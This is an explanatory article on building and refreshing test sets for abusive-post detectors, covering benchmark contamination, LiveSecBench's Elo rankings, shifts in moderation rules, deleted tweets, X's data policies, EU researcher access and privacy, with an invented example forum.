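Most regularly updated benchmarks test general abilities such as mathematics and programming. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews how the builders of such benchmarks try to keep test questions out of training data. LiveBench takes questions from recent sources, such as mathematics competitions from the past 12 months, and its builders add new ones every few months. ForecastBench, which tests how well models predict events, gets new questions daily.

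Recent test questions can still overlap with a model's training data. Chen and colleagues warn that competitions are likely to reuse problems, so a model may have trained on something very close to a new question. People also paste old slogans and jokes into new forum arguments, so a post written after a model's training cut-off may be a copy of one from years before. The test set's builders can search older posts for near-duplicates, but they can't search training data that a developer keeps secret.

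The survey also proposes criteria for judging updated benchmarks. One is that difficulty should stay stable, since otherwise a lower score could mean either a harder test or less leakage. The survey gave no credit for this to four of the five benchmarks that rely mainly on new material. Another criterion is that versions should overlap as little as possible, which conflicts with deliberately including a shared block. Keeping the block private reduces the risk of leakage while still allowing comparison between versions.

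Builders can limit how much of a fixed test set ends up in training data. They can put a unique string of characters in the files so that developers can recognise and remove them, but this depends on the developers' cooperation. They can also encrypt the files, or withhold the labels and score submissions themselves. Chen and colleagues point out that withholding labels makes it harder for others to check the results and study the errors.

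At least one safety benchmark has planned updates. *LiveSecBench* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests how safely language models respond to Chinese prompts. The team starts from public incidents and community feedback, then uses a language model to vary the scenario, the victim or the method of each attack. The second edition, from December 2025, has 852 questions in five areas, including bias and privacy. The team planned another for March 2026, with new tests of image generation and AI agents.

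Li and colleagues remove questions once most leading models can pass them. This keeps the test hard but would make ordinary percentage scores misleading. If a model passes 800 of 1,000 questions, removing 300 that it and nearly every other model pass lowers its score from 80% to 71% (500 of 700).

LiveSecBench instead uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A judge compares two models' answers, and the winner gains points. If the models' ratings are *R*₁ and *R*₂, the first model's expected chance of winning is

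*E* = 1 / [1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400)]

and a win raises its rating by *K*(1 − *E*), where *K* is a constant. The loser's rating falls by the same amount. The ratings therefore rank models against each other and don't measure how safe they are. If every model became safer to the same degree, the ratings could stay exactly where they were. A model that hadn't changed could also fall in the next edition because stronger rivals had entered.

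LiveSecBench mainly keeps its method constant, and its evaluation code is public. Li and colleagues don't describe any questions that stay in every edition. The judge model may change too. In December 2025 it was DeepSeek-V3.2, which was also one of the 57 models in the ranking and came eighth. Its decisions matched human ones in 98.5% of 200 comparisons, so it was probably a good judge overall, but the sample is too small to show much about whether it favoured itself.

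### When the rules change and the posts don't

Sometimes the posts are still suitable but the forum has new rules. To study this case, Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, labelled 2,000 English texts separately under four sets of rules. The rules for shopping reviews forbid all insults, for example, while those for live chat about computer games forbid only insults about gender and a few kinds of hate and discrimination. Since the texts are the same, a change in score can't come from new topics or words.

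GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the gaming rules. Dong and colleagues suggest that models classify texts by how offensive the words sound instead of by the given rule. This may well be true, but much of the gap could be because fewer texts break the gaming rules. General insults are the most common violation in the dataset, and the gaming rules allow them. Having fewer violations would by itself lower the precision of a model that applied both sets of rules equally well.

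The labels also warrant some caution, because three language models voted on them and people decided only when all three disagreed. One of the three, DeepSeek-v3.1, was also among the models tested. Another model had merged some of the shorter texts into more complicated cases.

GMP labels the behaviour (such as "insult") and its target (such as "gender") separately. The Eastmere builders could do the same. Then, if the forum later decides to allow insults against councillors but not against farm workers, the builders can work out most of the new labels without rereading the posts. They should also keep the prompt the same apart from the new rule, since adding two worked examples, with nothing else changed, raised the average F1 on Dong and colleagues' task by 0.03.

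### Posts that disappear

A test set can also change unintentionally. Many Twitter datasets included only tweet IDs and labels, so later researchers had to download the text again, and some tweets were no longer available.

Jin and colleagues had to retrieve the tweet text for two of the five datasets in their study of ageing. After they also removed duplicates and undated tweets, 3,962 of the 6,928 Italian tweets (57%) remained. They could use 37,881 of the 80,000 tweets from Founta and colleagues, though this count also excludes spam. The Spanish dataset included the text, and they kept all 6,000 tweets. This suggests that missing posts caused much of the loss in the other two datasets, but the published counts don't separate missing posts from duplicates.

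The missing posts are unlikely to be a random sample. Platforms remove abusive posts and suspend the people who write them, so the worst abuse may disappear first. Two teams that download the same list a year apart will then test on different posts, and the later team's set may have a smaller share of abusive posts and milder abuse. Their scores aren't comparable, even though both name the same dataset.

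If the original builders saved every detector's answers, they can recalculate all the old scores on the posts that remain. They can do this without the deleted text, using only the ID numbers, labels and saved answers.

### Who may collect and share posts

Builders can't always avoid these losses by publishing the text. X's *Developer Policy* requires developers to delete their copies of posts that have been deleted on X, as soon as reasonably possible or within 24 hours of a request. A test set of X posts therefore can't be both fixed and compliant. Developers may generally share only identification numbers. They also need written permission to publish findings about content that breaks X's rules, which would include much research on hate speech.

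X makes exceptions for small amounts of full text, but its pages give different rules. The policy allows 500 posts per recipient per day, while *Restricted use cases* allows 50,000 and says that developers shouldn't make them public. The pages also differ on whether academics can share unlimited ID numbers or only as many as X has approved. Anyone who plans to publish a test set should get X's answer in writing. Regular refreshes also cost money, since X has replaced its $200 entry-level subscription with a charge for each request (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*).

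In the European Union, researchers have another route to data because Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give them access (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). One part of the article covers public posts, and another covers internal data, which only researchers vetted by regulators can request. The European Commission published the detailed rules for internal data in July 2025 and was still helping to launch the first requests in May 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*).

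Researchers have had difficulty accessing public posts on X. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, and *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) attributes €40 million of this to failures in researchers' access. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision also means platforms can't use high prices to restrict research or contracts to ban automated collection.

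In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the problems and gave the company six months to carry it out, although a board of national regulators had found the plan inadequate overall, as MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) reports. Elon Musk, X's owner, is trying to overturn the fine, with support from the US government.

Reddit joined the list of very large platforms on 31 August 2026. It has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). Researchers should then also be able to use Article 40 to get Reddit posts. Other uses remain subject to Reddit's terms.

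Article 40 helps researchers collect posts more than it helps them publish a test set. X's developer agreement (2025) limits this access to research on systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content. It also forbids researchers to share the data with anyone outside their approved application, except with regulators or where the law requires it. A team could build a new edition every year and publish the scores, but another team would have to apply for its own access to repeat the test. Article 40 doesn't apply to Eastmere's forum, which is far too small, so the builders need its owner's permission.

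### People in the news

Trend-based keywords make privacy harder to protect because they find posts about people whom readers can identify. These include private individuals, such as a farm worker whom the local paper once quoted, as well as public figures like Councillor Dunmore. A resident may delete an angry insult the next day, but if the test set is public, anyone who downloads it can still read the insult.

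Removing usernames isn't enough to hide who wrote a post, since a search for its exact words may lead to the author. Jin and colleagues replaced usernames and web links with placeholders before running their models, but names in the text can still identify people. The builders could replace the names of private people with invented ones. This may make the test less realistic, because some posts are recognisably abusive only to people who know whom they are about. Rewording whole posts would protect their authors better, but the test would no longer consist of real posts, and some labels might become wrong.

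It is safer for the builders to keep the text on their own computer, let others submit detectors, and return only the scores. This protects the people in the posts and reduces leakage. The builders could let approved researchers inspect the posts under an agreement, so that someone outside the team can still check for wrong labels. They should also remove posts on request and list the IDs of the removed posts, so that everyone can compare scores on the same remaining posts.

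### What the documentation should record

Later readers can judge a score only if they know how the builders chose and labelled the posts. The table shows what the Eastmere builders might record for one edition.

| Information | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Collection dates | 1–31 March 2026, plus the date of each post |
| Keywords and their sources | "Fairview", "farm workers", "#SaveFairview" and "Dunmore", from the local paper and forum threads; "pickers", from frequent words in matching posts |
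| Posts per keyword | "Fairview" 1,400, "farm workers" 700, "Dunmore" 600, "#SaveFairview" 300; 2,500 in total because some posts match several. "Pickers" added 300 |
| Labeller | Exact model version, prompt, labelling date and version of the labelling guide |
| Audit results | Residents rejected 6 of 200 "harmless" labels and 50 of 200 "toxic" labels |
| Changes since publication | 14 posts removed on request, with their numbers |
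| Review date | 1 April 2027, or when the council decides about the hotel, if that is sooner |

Each post needs its own date, because nobody can split the posts by month using only a date range for the whole collection. The keyword counts show whether one term dominates the set. Listing each keyword's source lets another team repeat the search, or check whether a campaign group pushed a hashtag into the list. The audit should give separate results for posts labelled toxic and posts labelled harmless.

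On the review date, the builders can label a small sample of current posts and run a few detectors on them. If the detectors have about the same error rates as before and rank in the same order, the old edition can stay in use for another year. If not, the builders should publish a new edition and mark the old one as suitable only for comparisons with past results.
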